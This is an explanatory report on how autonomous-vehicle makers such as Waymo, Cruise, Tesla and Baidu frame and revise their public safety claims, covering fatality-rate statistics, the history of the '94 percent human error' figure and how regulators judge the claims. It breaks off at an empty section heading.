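# The safety argument for autonomous vehicles: how it is made, judged and revised

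## What an autonomous vehicle safety claim is and who judges it

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a vehicle whose software does all the driving within set conditions, with no human expected to take over. Several companies now run fleets of AVs as robotaxis, which carry paying passengers. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States alone, and the companies' main argument for putting AVs on public roads is that their software will kill fewer. Regulators, courts, insurers and everyone who shares a street with the vehicles have to decide whether to believe that, and they do not all look at the same evidence.

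### Driver assistance and driverless operation

Most of the automation on the road is driver assistance, software that steers and brakes while a human must supervise, as in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The usual scale for classifying driving automation comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body.

| Level | What the software does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes for a moment, at most | Drives |
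| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and corrects the software |
| 3 | Does all the driving in set conditions | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving in set conditions, and brings the car to a safe stop if it cannot go on | Nothing, and need not be there |
| 5 | Does all the driving anywhere a person could | Nothing |

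Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, robotaxis are Level 4, and nobody operates a Level 5 vehicle. For a safety claim, the biggest change between levels is the loss of the human supervisor. When a Level 2 car crashes, the software has failed and so has the person whose job was to catch its mistakes. That job gets harder as the software improves, because people are bad at watching a machine that almost never errs. Yoshida and Koopman's *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success* points out that the best Level 2 cars can finish whole trips without help.

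Level 4 driving still involves people. Remote staff advise a robotaxi when its software cannot resolve a situation, but Chari (2024) explains in *Points of reference* that they do not take control of the vehicle. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, objects to the word "autonomous" because of this human involvement.

Crashes of supervised cars probably color what people think of driverless ones, because the two are easily confused. Tesla sells a system called Full Self-Driving that requires a driver, but it also runs robotaxis with no driver, some of them the same Model Y that owners can buy. When Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles in December 2026, Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether the total included supervised miles. Federal crash reporting covers both kinds of system, so a headline count of "self-driving"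 crashes may mix them. Even the death that people most often cite against driverless cars, that of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, involved an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel.

### The fleets at the end of 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is by far the largest operator in the United States. It was carrying passengers in 14 cities by early September (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Its November recall filings cover 4,488 vehicles, which Rivers (2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*) takes to be the whole fleet. Its cars averaged 3.9 million miles a week with no human driver in the second quarter, against 558,000 for Tesla's in their best week, according to an October report (Lambert 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Waymo's cars currently drive roughly one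 mile for every 16,000 that Americans drive. The company told investors it would grow from about 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Tesla has more than 1,300 robotaxis by one tracker's count, most of them in Texas and Florida. The largest Chinese service, Baidu's Apollo Go, reports 30 cities worldwide and about 21 million autonomous miles in the third quarter, but *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, notes that its operations in those cities range from road testing to full driverless service. Amazon's Zoox and the Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide are smaller.

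### Two kinds of case for safety

To engineers, a safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts from a claim such as "this vehicle is acceptably safe carrying passengers on these streets, day and night", splits that into smaller claims (it detects pedestrians in the dark, it stops for emergency vehicles) and attaches evidence to each, so a skeptical assessor can identify any claim that lacks support.

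A public safety argument consists of the claims and stories a company uses to persuade the public, the press and politicians that its vehicles are safe. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, made one to business leaders at the APEC summit in November 2026. He told them that more than a million people die on the world's roads each year and that robotaxis are about ten times as safe as human drivers. According to 凤凰网's *李彦宏：自动驾驶安全性约为人类司机10倍* (2026), Li did not give the type of crash, the mileage or a description of the human drivers in the comparison. The figure may be right, but nobody could check it from what he said.

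An event can weaken a safety case without affecting the public safety argument, even when every number is correct. Suppose a robotaxi drives into a lane that a road crew has closed, and hits nobody. The fleet's crash rate does not change, so neither does the public safety argument. In the safety case, the same event is evidence against the claim that the car recognizes closed lanes, and the engineers have to fix the car or revise the claim. Waymo had several such incidents in autumn 2026.

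For most of the industry's history, the public has heard the second kind of case without any assurance that a regulator had examined the first. According to Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024), no level of US government then required companies to show that their cars were reasonably safe. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, had raised the idea of requiring safety cases in December 2020 but never finished the rule. California asked the manufacturer to state that it had tested the car and "reasonably determined" that it was safe.

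### One death in 91 million miles

In 2025 an estimated 36,640 people died on American roads, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven, down from 1.19 in 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* puts the rate for January to June 2026 at 1.02, from an estimated 16,750 deaths. But the rate tends to be lower in the first half of a year than in the second, as the quarterly rates in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* show for 2014 to 2016, so the full-year 1.10 is the better benchmark.

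One person dies on US roads for about every 91 million miles driven. The average American driver covers some 13,500 miles a year and would need more than 6,700 years to reach 91 million. "Human drivers are really amazingly safe," Philip Koopman, a professor of autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Chari. The national toll is large only because Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year.

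Deaths are so rare that a fleet's death rate is hard to measure. If the true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is about e^(−*rn*). To rule out the rate *r* with 95 percent confidence, that chance has to fall to 5 percent, which happens when *n* reaches about 3/*r*. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this calculation to a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The result was 275 million miles without a death, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reported at the time. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 430 million miles. It also rises if the comparison is stricter. The national rate includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and Koopman estimates that unimpaired drivers go around 200 million miles between deaths. Showing that a fleet matches them would take about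 600 million miles without a death.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that the fleets of their day would need tens or hundreds of years to drive such distances, and that test driving alone could not prove safety before release. The second conclusion still holds, but the first is out of date. At its present pace, Waymo drives 275 million miles in about 16 months, and by the end of June 2026 it had logged 271.3 million without a human driver. But 275 million miles without a death would show only that a fleet is no worse than the average American driver. Showing that it is somewhat better would take far more driving. The software also changes over that distance, so the early miles are partly evidence about older versions. Yoshida and Koopman think the industry still needs hundreds of millions more miles to know whether robotaxis save lives.

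The same rarity makes any single death stand out. About a hundred people die on American roads on an ordinary day, and few of those deaths reach the national news. Waymo's cars drive about 200 million miles a year, so if they were as deadly as average American driving, they would be involved in about two deaths a year, each publicly linked to the company. If the fleet grew fivefold, as Waymo plans, and its death rate fell to a fifth of the human rate, there would still be about two deaths a year. The public could therefore see as many deaths involving a company's cars as before, even if the company kept all its promises about safety per mile.

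Companies argue from averages because harm is so rare that only an average over many millions of miles can measure it. The public mostly encounters individual events, such as a ride, a video of a car in floodwater, or a crash.

### Who judges the claim, and what each can check

Riders can judge how comfortably and considerately a car drives. When Chari pressed the "pull over" button during a ride in Phoenix, the car lurched toward the sidewalk in the middle of a bend, where a human driver would probably have waited for the road to straighten. Such experiences show how a car drives, but a rider would learn almost nothing about the death rate from a lifetime of smooth rides. Riders also bring their own standard. "You get in it, you expect it to work perfectly," Reimer told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, adding that people shouldn't expect that.

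Pedestrians, cyclists, road crews and firefighters never chose to take part, but they see the cars from outside and are well placed to judge what a crash rate leaves out. Aviral Shrivastava, an Arizona State University researcher whom Chari interviewed, separates safety errors, such as running a red light, from interaction errors, in which the car responds wrongly to someone else, such as a police officer giving a hand signal, a fire truck or a construction crew. Shrivastava thought in 2024 that companies had nearly solved safety errors but were struggling with interaction errors, and that nobody had a way to measure interaction errors. Bystanders can still record them on their phones. Yoshida and Koopman list incidents in which robotaxis were on light-rail tracks, passed stopped school buses or blocked emergency vehicles, and they doubt that a statistical argument can persuade people to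 disregard what they have seen themselves.

Regulators can demand more. NHTSA has required crash reports since 2021 for both driver-assistance systems and driverless cars, and it can investigate defects and order recalls, but it acts mostly after the fact. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues autonomous driving permits and can suspend them, and in November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The state's Public Utilities Commission licenses passenger service and collects ride data. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) used that data to report 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September, and found that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. This affects any death rate, because an empty car has no occupant who could die in a crash.

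Outsiders can see some of this. The data files that Waymo (2025) publishes include miles by location and a list of crashes with their federal report numbers, so researchers can check the list against the government's. The miles are harder to verify, because the federal order did not ask for them when Brookings reviewed it in 2024. Chari also found that companies could redact much of a crash report as confidential business information. Comparing two companies is harder still, because Tesla reports weekly and Waymo reports about three months after each quarter ends. In October, Elon Musk declared victory in Austin by comparing Tesla's best week there with Waymo's average for the spring.

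A court examines one crash at a time, in more detail than anyone else outside the company. Lawyers can compel the company to hand over sensor logs, video and internal messages, but only after someone has been harmed and sued, or a prosecutor has brought charges. The evidence covers that crash and the decisions behind it, which may be unrepresentative of the fleet.

Unlike most of these judges, insurers already work with averages. They hold claims records for very large numbers of human drivers, so they don't need a robotaxi company's figures for human driving to make a comparison. Waymo's published research includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re, as Quartz (2026) noted. But insurers still rely on the company to report how many miles its cars have driven, and those miles come from mapped urban roads in a few places. Waymo gives mileage for five metropolitan areas, and Phoenix accounts for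 a third of the total.

Investors see fleet plans, costs and ride counts, and in a private deal they also see whatever else they can negotiate. DiMauro reported that Waymo had borrowed $5 billion, partly to buy cars. Lenders have reason to care about the crash rate, but in 2026 operators also lost business over events other than crashes. Baidu had to stop offering paid rides across Wuhan after many of its cars halted abnormally in late March. Waymo paused freeway service nationwide twice, the second time over incidents that, the company said, involved no collisions or injuries.

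## The first argument: removing human error

By July 2015, the cars of Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had driven themselves a little over a million miles. That was far too few to measure their rate of fatal crashes, so the early public safety argument relied on crashes by human drivers. Companies and officials said that about 94 percent of crashes are due to human error, and that a car with no human driver cannot make such errors.

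### What the investigators recorded

The figure comes from a survey that Congress ordered, for which NHTSA investigated 6,949 crashes between 2005 and 2007. According to *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022), the sample included only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight in which someone called an ambulance and at least one vehicle needed a tow. The survey therefore missed crashes in the hours after midnight, when drunk driving is common, and few of the crashes it covered were fatal.

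For each crash, researchers went to the scene and recorded how the vehicle had been moving, the event that led to the first impact, the immediate reason for that event (which NHTSA calls the "critical reason"), and any other factors that made a crash more likely. The critical reason is often the last failure in a chain, and the researchers normally named one per crash.

Santokh Singh's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (NHTSA, 2015) covers 5,470 crashes, weighted to represent about 2.2 million. Researchers assigned the critical reason to the driver in 94 percent of them, to the vehicle in 2 percent and to the road or weather in 2 percent, and could not determine one in the rest. Singh warned readers against treating the critical reason as the crash's cause or as a finding of fault.

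Suppose a driver reading a text message on a wide, badly lit road hits someone crossing far from any crosswalk. The researcher would probably name the driver's inattention as the critical reason. The lighting and the missing crosswalk would be recorded as associated factors, which the 94 percent does not include. Road design was the critical reason in only about 1,000 of the 2.2 million crashes. The researchers also inspected vehicles mostly from the outside, so they were more likely to notice a bald tire than a hidden fault.

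The driver does nearly all the work of driving, so the last failure before a crash is nearly always the driver's. If software drove every car and NHTSA repeated the survey, researchers would presumably assign most critical reasons to the software. The survey also did not count the crashes that drivers avoided, so a 94 percent share for driver error is compatible with very good driving and with a rate of one death per 91 million miles.

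### How 94 percent became a promise

Five months after the summary, Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, applied the figure to the more than a million people who die on the world's roads each year, although it came from a survey of American crashes, most of them not fatal. In Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015), Urmson said that solving the problem would "prevent the majority of traffic-related deaths and injuries".

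Mark Rosekind, then the head of NHTSA, made a similar change in January 2016. FleetOwner's *The 94% number* (2016) reported him as saying that a human mistake was the critical factor in 94 percent of fatal crashes. In July he told a conference on automated vehicles that accounting for all those human choices could "potentially prevent or mitigate 19 of every 20 crashes", according to NHTSA's *Remarks* (2016). He thus treated the share of crashes in which a driver made the last error as the share that automation might prevent.

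In September 2016, officials gave the 94 percent figure different meanings within a few days. NHTSA's *Request for Comment on "Federal Automated Vehicles Policy"* (2016) said that 94 percent of crashes "can be tied to a human choice or behavior". A U.S. Department of Transportation press release quoted Rosekind as saying that human choice or error "caused" 94 percent of crashes. In *Self-driving, yes, but also safe*, an op-ed published the same week, President Obama (2016) attributed 94 percent of road deaths to human error or choice.

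Companies then repeated the figure. Waymo's *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving* (2017) stated in its opening paragraphs that 94 percent of crashes "involve" human error, which is defensible wording. General Motors' *Self-Driving Safety Report* (2018) began "Imagine a world with no car crashes" and called driver error the "primary cause" of 94 percent of crashes. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, cited the number in a 2018 order allowing driverless operation in the state, as Chari noted. Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao told a television interviewer in January 2018 that 94 percent of accidents happen "because of human error", according to the transport news site Streetsblog.

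By December 2018, NHTSA's web page *Automated Vehicles for Safety* described the safety potential of AVs as "rooted in one critical and tragic fact", that 94 percent of serious crashes are due to human error. The agency was now reading the figure in the way its own summary had warned against.

### Does removing the driver remove the crash?

The fact that crashes have several causes, which critics often raise as an objection, does not by itself defeat the industry's argument. If a crash needs both a distracted driver and a dark road, removing the distraction prevents it. The argument's weaker step is the assumption that software will succeed wherever the driver failed. A parked truck hides a child from a camera as well as from a driver, and software also has to judge the gap when turning across traffic.

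The argument is strongest for drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted, because software doesn't drink, fall asleep or read text messages. In a talk at the Volpe Center, a federal transport research center, Urmson promised systems that would "pay attention 100 percent of the time". In Singh's tables, failures to recognize a hazard, which include distraction, made up 41 percent of the driver errors, and sleep and similar lapses another 7 percent. Together they come to about 45 percent of all the crashes. This is a generous ceiling on what constant attention could prevent, because some of those drivers were paying attention and still did not see the hazard.

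The case may be stronger for deaths than for crashes. *Greater Road Safety*, a page from the automakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, attributes about one-third of US road deaths to impaired driving, a far larger share than the survey's crash data would suggest. But AVs can prevent drunk driving only if they carry people who would otherwise have driven drunk. A robotaxi that replaces a sober commuter's trip has to be safer than a sober driver, which is harder than being safer than a drunk one.

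Shetty, Tavafoghi and colleagues similarly thought, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Deployment*, that widespread use of AVs would probably eliminate crashes caused by impaired, distracted and reckless drivers. They found it unclear whether AVs would prevent many of the crashes for which no driver is directly responsible, and warned that deploying AVs without adequate assessment might increase crashes.

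Automation could increase errors because software makes mistakes of its own. *Autonomous Vehicles Do We Really Know The Risks* (2022) argues that AVs are likely to introduce new errors in how people and machines interact. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 had trouble identifying her at the side of the road, failed to predict that she would cross, and then failed to avoid her. Alertness would not have fixed the failure to predict, because predicting what a person will do is a different skill from seeing them.

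### The insurance institute's estimate

In 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, tried to estimate how many crashes would remain. *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby, 2020) used the files of more than 5,000 crashes from the same federal survey and sorted all the driver errors into five categories, instead of looking only at the last failure. The shares below, as reported in Axios' *Parsing Autonomous Vehicle claims* (2020), add up to more than 100 percent because one crash could involve several kinds of error.

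| Kind of error | Examples | Share of crashes | Did the study assume AVs avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving | Distraction, blocked view, noticing a hazard too late | 24% | Yes, if it was the only kind of error |
| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or another car's speed | 17% | No |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, aggressive driving, following too closely | 39% | No |
| Execution and performance | Wrong evasive maneuver, overcorrecting | 23% | No |
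| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, sleep | 10% | Yes |

The researchers then imagined that every vehicle on the road was an AV. They assumed that these cars would prevent the crashes due only to perception errors, 23 percent of the total, and those involving an incapacitated driver, another 10 percent. The other two-thirds might still happen unless companies programmed the cars to put safety ahead of speed and convenience, according to IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020).

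Some of these assumptions favor the AVs, since the study assumed that their sensors worked perfectly and their systems never broke down. But it also assumed that they would otherwise take the same risks as people, which counts heavily against them. The result is therefore a warning about AVs that drive like humans, though it is easy to misread as a forecast.

The industry attacked that assumption. Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition of AV companies and advocacy groups, replied on the day the study came out. PAVE (2020) argued that the study's own figures imply AVs would prevent 72 percent of crashes if they do not speed or break the law. The group also called estimating such rates at all "fundamentally speculative", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Autonomous Car Makers Dispute Insurance Study's Low Estimate of Crashes* (2020). No developer had even hinted that riders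 could trade safety for speed, according to Automotive Fleet's *Industry Group Disputes IIHS Study on Life-Saving Potential of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020).

PAVE had a good point that programmers can rule out speeding. However, a company can still trade safety for time without offering riders the choice, by deciding how fast its cars pass a row of parked vehicles or how long they wait for a gap. The 72 percent figure that the coalition put forward in defending the technology is also well short of 94, and would leave more than a quarter of crashes in place.

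IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same places. This does not directly test the institute's 2020 estimate, because it covers one company in four cities, where human drivers can still run into its cars. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Waymo's cars take the same risks as people.

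### One hundred crashes

If AVs did all of the driving in which people would have had 100 crashes, and avoided 33 of those crashes without adding any, 67 would remain. If they also had 10 crashes that a human driver would not have had, perhaps by braking for an obstacle that isn't there, the total would be 77, a reduction of 23 percent instead of 33.

| Crashes avoided out of 100 | No new crashes | 10 new crashes | 35 new crashes |
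|---|---|---|---|
| 94, as in the slogan | 6 | 16 | 41 |
| 72, as in PAVE's reply | 28 | 38 | 63 |
| 33, as in the IIHS study | 67 | 77 | 102 |

The step from "94 percent human error" to "94 percent fewer crashes" assumes the 6 in the top row of the table. In the bottom right, the AVs crash more often than the people they replaced, even though they never drive drunk.

A measured crash rate gives only the net result of crashes avoided and crashes added. If ordinary drivers would have had 100 crashes, a fleet with 68 percent fewer might have avoided 70 and added 2, or avoided 90 and added 22. People would probably notice the 22, since no ordinary driver would have had those crashes. Counting crashes also gives a dented door the same weight as a death. If drunk drivers' crashes are deadlier than most, preventing 33 of the 100 crashes could save more than 33 percent of the lives. New crashes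 could reduce that benefit if they tended to hit pedestrians.

### What became of the figure

Waymo dropped the number from its safety report before the government did. The September 2020 edition (Waymo, 2020) left it out of the introduction and the page of statistics, though an endnote still cited the NHTSA summary. Chari still found the number in the company's marketing in 2024.

The most prominent critic was Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport disasters and recommends changes. "Stop with the 94%!" she tweeted in October 2021, as Vice reported. In January 2022 she told the Associated Press that the figure was "dangerous" because it relieved everybody else of responsibility, including the Department of Transportation. NHTSA promised to update its wording, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB's Homendy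 Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*.

The agency removed the number within days. Homendy explained her objection at more length in Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022). She argued that planners, road engineers, carmakers and regulators all make decisions that lead to crashes, and that using a number to blame the driver lets them avoid responsibility. She said AV companies had used NHTSA's page to say, "Our car will just fix it." When asked for the right percentage, Homendy did not offer one. Her complaint differs from the insurance institute's because it would hold even if AVs worked perfectly. A city that expects software to solve the problem may put off redesigning a road where people are dying now.

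By July 2026 the same NHTSA page gave no percentage, and its wording was much closer to the survey's findings. According to the page, automated driving systems take the human driver out of the sequence that ends in a crash, and may offer large safety benefits "at their maturity".

The figure has lasted longer outside the government. General Motors still had its "no car crashes" page online in April 2025, though by October its *Safety Through a Human Lens* made the softer claim that human error "contributes to almost 90%" of crashes. In March 2026, MyCarDoesWhat's *Safety Benefits*, a page that teaches drivers about driver assistance, still attributed about 94 percent of 2016's road deaths to human error. That month, Reason Foundation's *Colorado House Bill 26-1286 would effectively ban driverless commercial trucks* (2026), testimony from a libertarian think tank, cited NHTSA for the claim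 that human error or misbehavior is "a critical factor" in more than 90 percent of crashes.

The industry's main trade association has made the argument without relying on the number. Farrah (2025), in *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, told a House subcommittee that AVs could reduce crashes and deaths by "removing opportunities for human error". By then, companies with enough driverless miles had begun to emphasize their own crash rates instead.

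## How the industry's safety claims have been revised

The 94 percent figure supported only one version of the public safety argument. Since about 2010, the industry has gone from promising an end to car crashes to promising a percentage reduction in some of them, and the evidence for its claims has grown. Companies often use an old version of the argument and a new one in the same advertisement or interview.

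### Promises about the future

Sebastian Thrun, who started Google's self-driving project, suggested around 2010 that computer-driven cars might reduce or even eliminate crashes, according to Zipper's *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026). In 2018, General Motors still invited readers to imagine a world with no crashes. Urmson made a more modest promise in 2015, to prevent most deaths and injuries.

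Waymo's wording was vaguer in November 2017, when it began testing cars near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo (2017) described an earlier ride as a glimpse of a "fully self-driving future" with safer roads, less stressful commutes and transport for people who cannot drive. Nobody could have refuted this, because it did not say how much safer the roads would be, or when. However, the company had too few driverless miles to offer data instead.

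The more ambitious promise persisted after the modest one appeared. In 2023 Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, partnered with Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), whose vision is a world with no more victims of drunk or drugged driving. Cruise said it "knows that world is possible". AVs alone could bring it about only if they carried everyone who would otherwise drive drunk.

### New names

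In January 2021 Waymo announced that it would stop calling its technology "self-driving". Waymo's *Why you'll hear us saying fully autonomous driving tech from now on* (2021) says that some automakers used the word for driver assistance, and that a driver who believed them might take risks such as letting go of the wheel. Waymo also renamed its public education campaign Let's Talk Autonomous Driving. The head of a partner charity for older people pointed out that driver assistance such as lane departure warnings does nothing for someone who can no longer drive.

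Waymo named no automaker when it dropped the term "self-driving", but *Self-driving pioneer Waymo dumps the term 'self-driving'*, a news report from the same month, contrasted its decision with Tesla's use of "full self-driving" for a system that needed an attentive driver. In November 2020, a Twitter user asked Waymo whether its technology was far more advanced than that of "the more vocal competitor with a misleading branding", and Waymo answered "Yes". Waymo's safety reason for the change is believable, because people do confuse the two kinds of system. But Waymo also had a commercial reason to separate itself from Tesla, and it had freely used "fully self-driving" in its own announcements a few years before.

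In early 2022, the industry's lobby group, the Self-Driving Coalition for Safer Streets, renamed itself the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (AVIA). By February 2, its general counsel was testifying to a House subcommittee under the new name (Wolf, 2022). Like Waymo, the group wanted more precise language to separate AVs from driver assistance, The Next Web (2022) reported. The same article criticized a New York Times writer for describing Super Cruise, General Motors' driver assistance system, as if drivers could stop paying attention.

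The wish for precision explains why the group dropped "Self-Driving" from its name, but not why it dropped "Safer Streets". The group still claimed, in a press release reprinted in Future Transport News' *Leading Trade Association for Autonomous Vehicles Unveils New Brand*, that its members' technology "improves safety and enhances mobility".

Tesla kept the name "Full Self-Driving" but changed the label after it. In early 2022 the label was "Beta", a software term for an unfinished product. In 2024 Tesla replaced it with "(Supervised)", which is more useful to drivers because it indicates that they have to watch the road. Regulators had already objected to Tesla's marketing, but that does not show why the company changed the label.

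None of this has changed ordinary speech much. Journalists, investors and officials still say "self-driving" for both kinds of system. Waymo's name for its technology, the Waymo Driver, may have had more effect, because it presents the software as a driver and so encourages comparison with human drivers.

### "Humans are terrible drivers"

Cruise made that comparison most bluntly in July 2023, when it ran a full-page advertisement in the New York Times and several local papers under the headline "Humans are terrible drivers". *Cruise Ad Saying Humans Are Terrible Drivers Draws Criticism* (Dnistran, 2023) reports that Cruise gave the number of people killed in American car crashes the year before, 42,795. Cruise also said that its own cars never drive distracted, drowsy or drunk, and that they had been the primary contributor to 92 percent fewer collisions. *Cruise Ad Insults Human Drivers,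 Gets Criticized* (Posky) quotes the advertisement's description of the cars as "designed to save lives".

Cruise had used the same theme in April, when it told Barrett (2023) that its cars "do not get distracted, they don't drive drunk", in an article about how little Americans trusted driverless vehicles. A Cruise spokesperson told Automotive News that the July advertisements were part of a push before August 10, when the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) was due to vote on letting the company charge for rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour.

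The two main numbers in the advertisement measure different things. The 42,795 figure counts deaths without accounting for miles driven. The 92 percent figure comes from Cruise's first million driverless miles and concerns collisions of any severity. At the average American death rate, human drivers would have had about a 99 percent chance of driving that far without a death, so Cruise's record could not show whether its cars would save lives. Human drivers go about 91 million miles between deaths, which also makes it hard to call them terrible on this measure.

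Cruise had reported 54 percent fewer collisions overall, 73 percent fewer with a meaningful risk of injury, and 92 percent fewer in which its car was the primary contributor. It chose to print the 92 percent figure, the largest and the one that depends on judging who contributed most. Cruise called its human benchmark "approximate" and published the research behind it only after announcing the results. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* describes that research, a substantial study, led by the University of Michigan, of 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving.

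Joan Claybrook, who ran NHTSA in the late 1970s, called it "unscrupulous" to use the suffering of crash victims to promote an unproven product. She also cited robotaxis that had blocked San Francisco streets and got in the way of police and firefighters. A Cruise spokesperson answered that pedestrian deaths were at a 40-year high and that local leaders should not be "blocking a critical technology with a strong safety record". Cruise had a reasonable point, because a regulator who compares robotaxis with a perfect driver rather than with ordinary drivers may delay a useful technology.

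In the blog post *AV Safety and the False Dilemma Fallacy* (2023), Koopman objected that Cruise had offered a false choice between human drivers who kill people and immature robotaxis that stay sober but make other mistakes. He suggested that companies instead explain why cities need robotaxis, then use balanced measures "stated in advance rather than cherry picked later" to show that the cars are no worse than human drivers while the technology develops. Ten days later he told a House subcommittee that people can drive more safely than they recently had, without any automation (Koopman (2023) cited an article on the advertisement in a footnote). Cruise had left better roads and ordinary safety features out of the choice it offered.

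The CPUC approved the expansion on August 10. In its announcement, a commissioner expressed belief in the technology's potential but conceded that the data needed to compare AVs with human drivers did not exist yet. Cruise therefore won the vote without persuading the regulator that the comparison in its advertisement was established. Within months its cars were off the road after one dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024.

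### Claims about the present

Waymo also reached a million miles with no human driver in early 2023, but it was more cautious in its claims about them. Its cars had been in two collisions of the kind people normally report to the police. Waymo (2023) argued that a comparison with human drivers would be valid only if the same reporting rules applied to both, because its cars record even very minor contact while databases of human crashes leave out many small collisions. It also wanted any benchmark to account for differences in driving conditions.

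This caution was appropriate. Two events in a million miles are statistically compatible with a true rate of about 0.2 to 7 per million. The insurance institute's later comparison implies a human rate of roughly 4 per million in the same places, which is well inside that range, so Waymo could not yet have known whether its good record was due to safer driving or luck.

By 2025 Waymo had driven far more miles and changed its message. *Robotaxi companies must do more to prove safety, Waymo co-CEO says* reports that in October of that year Tekedra Mawakana, the company's co-chief executive, cited company data showing its cars to be five times safer than human drivers, and 12 times safer with respect to pedestrians. Companies use "five times safer" to describe a crash rate 80 percent below the human rate. In its latest figures, Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark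 and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injury or worse.

In McKinsey's interview *'The inflection point has arrived'*, Waymo executive Saswat Panigrahi described the change exactly when he said that the company's 80 percent reduction in injury crashes was "based on empirical data, not forecasts or simulations". But he began the same answer by citing the more than 40,000 people who die on American roads each year and the "largely preventable human error" behind the deaths. A listener can easily take the measured result about injuries as proof of the older promise about deaths.

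When pressed, Waymo distinguishes between improving road safety overall and reducing deaths. Trent Victor, its director of safety research, told Zipper that Waymo was "already improving road safety in the cities where we operate", but acknowledged that it had not driven enough miles to draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone. It had driven about 127 million miles at the time. The Economist went further in October 2025, concluding that robotaxis were "almost certainly saving lives".

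### "Will society accept that?"

At the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in San Francisco on October 27, 2025, Kirsten Korosec, TechCrunch's transportation editor, described a scenario to Mawakana in which robotaxis reduce road deaths in the United States but one eventually causes a fatal crash. "Will society accept a death potentially caused by a robot?" Korosec asked.

Asked whether society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi, Waymo co-CEO Mawakana answered, "I think that society will." In the longest account, Slashdot's *Society Will Accept a Death Caused By a Robotaxi, Waymo Co-CEO Says*, she answers slowly and treats the question as one for the whole industry. She said the challenge was to make sure society has "a high enough bar on safety" for companies to meet, and called for openness about the fact that "it's not perfection". She later said that Waymo worries about the days when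 a fatal crash happens: "We don't say 'whether.' We say 'when.' And we plan for them."

Her answer was repeated without Korosec's condition that deaths overall would fall. The headline of The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death* also applied it to a death caused by one of Waymo's own cars, though she had been speaking about the industry. The Daily Dot reported that the remark seemed callous and out of touch to many people, and presented it as an admission that the first robotaxi death was coming. By the end of 2025, Waymo's cars had already been in two fatal crashes, though they were not directly responsible for either.

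The full exchange is more candid than most of the industry's earlier statements, because a company that plans for fatal crashes has given up the promise of a world without them. *Waymo's co-CEO on the challenge of scaling robotaxis safely* (O'Kane, 2025) reports that Mawakana also refused to discuss how many incidents would be allowable, on the grounds that people are already dying on the roads and Waymo's cars have to share those roads with human drivers. This answer is weaker, because it is fair to ask a company that says society should hold it to a high bar what that bar is.

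Her prediction also depends on what "accept" means. The Independent took her to mean that a death would not threaten Waymo's continued operation, which is different from the public forgiving it. Cruise's experience is a reason for doubt, since the company did not last even though the pedestrian its car dragged survived. Koopman thinks the industry has made itself vulnerable by urging everyone to compare robotaxis with human drivers. His *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that people will make that comparison one crash at a time, by asking whether they would have avoided it themselves.

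Mawakana also focused on competitors' lack of disclosure. Asked which companies were making roads safer, she said she didn't know, "because they're not telling us what's happening with their fleets". When a company already has data, demanding that others publish theirs benefits the public and also helps the company compete.

### The medical trial

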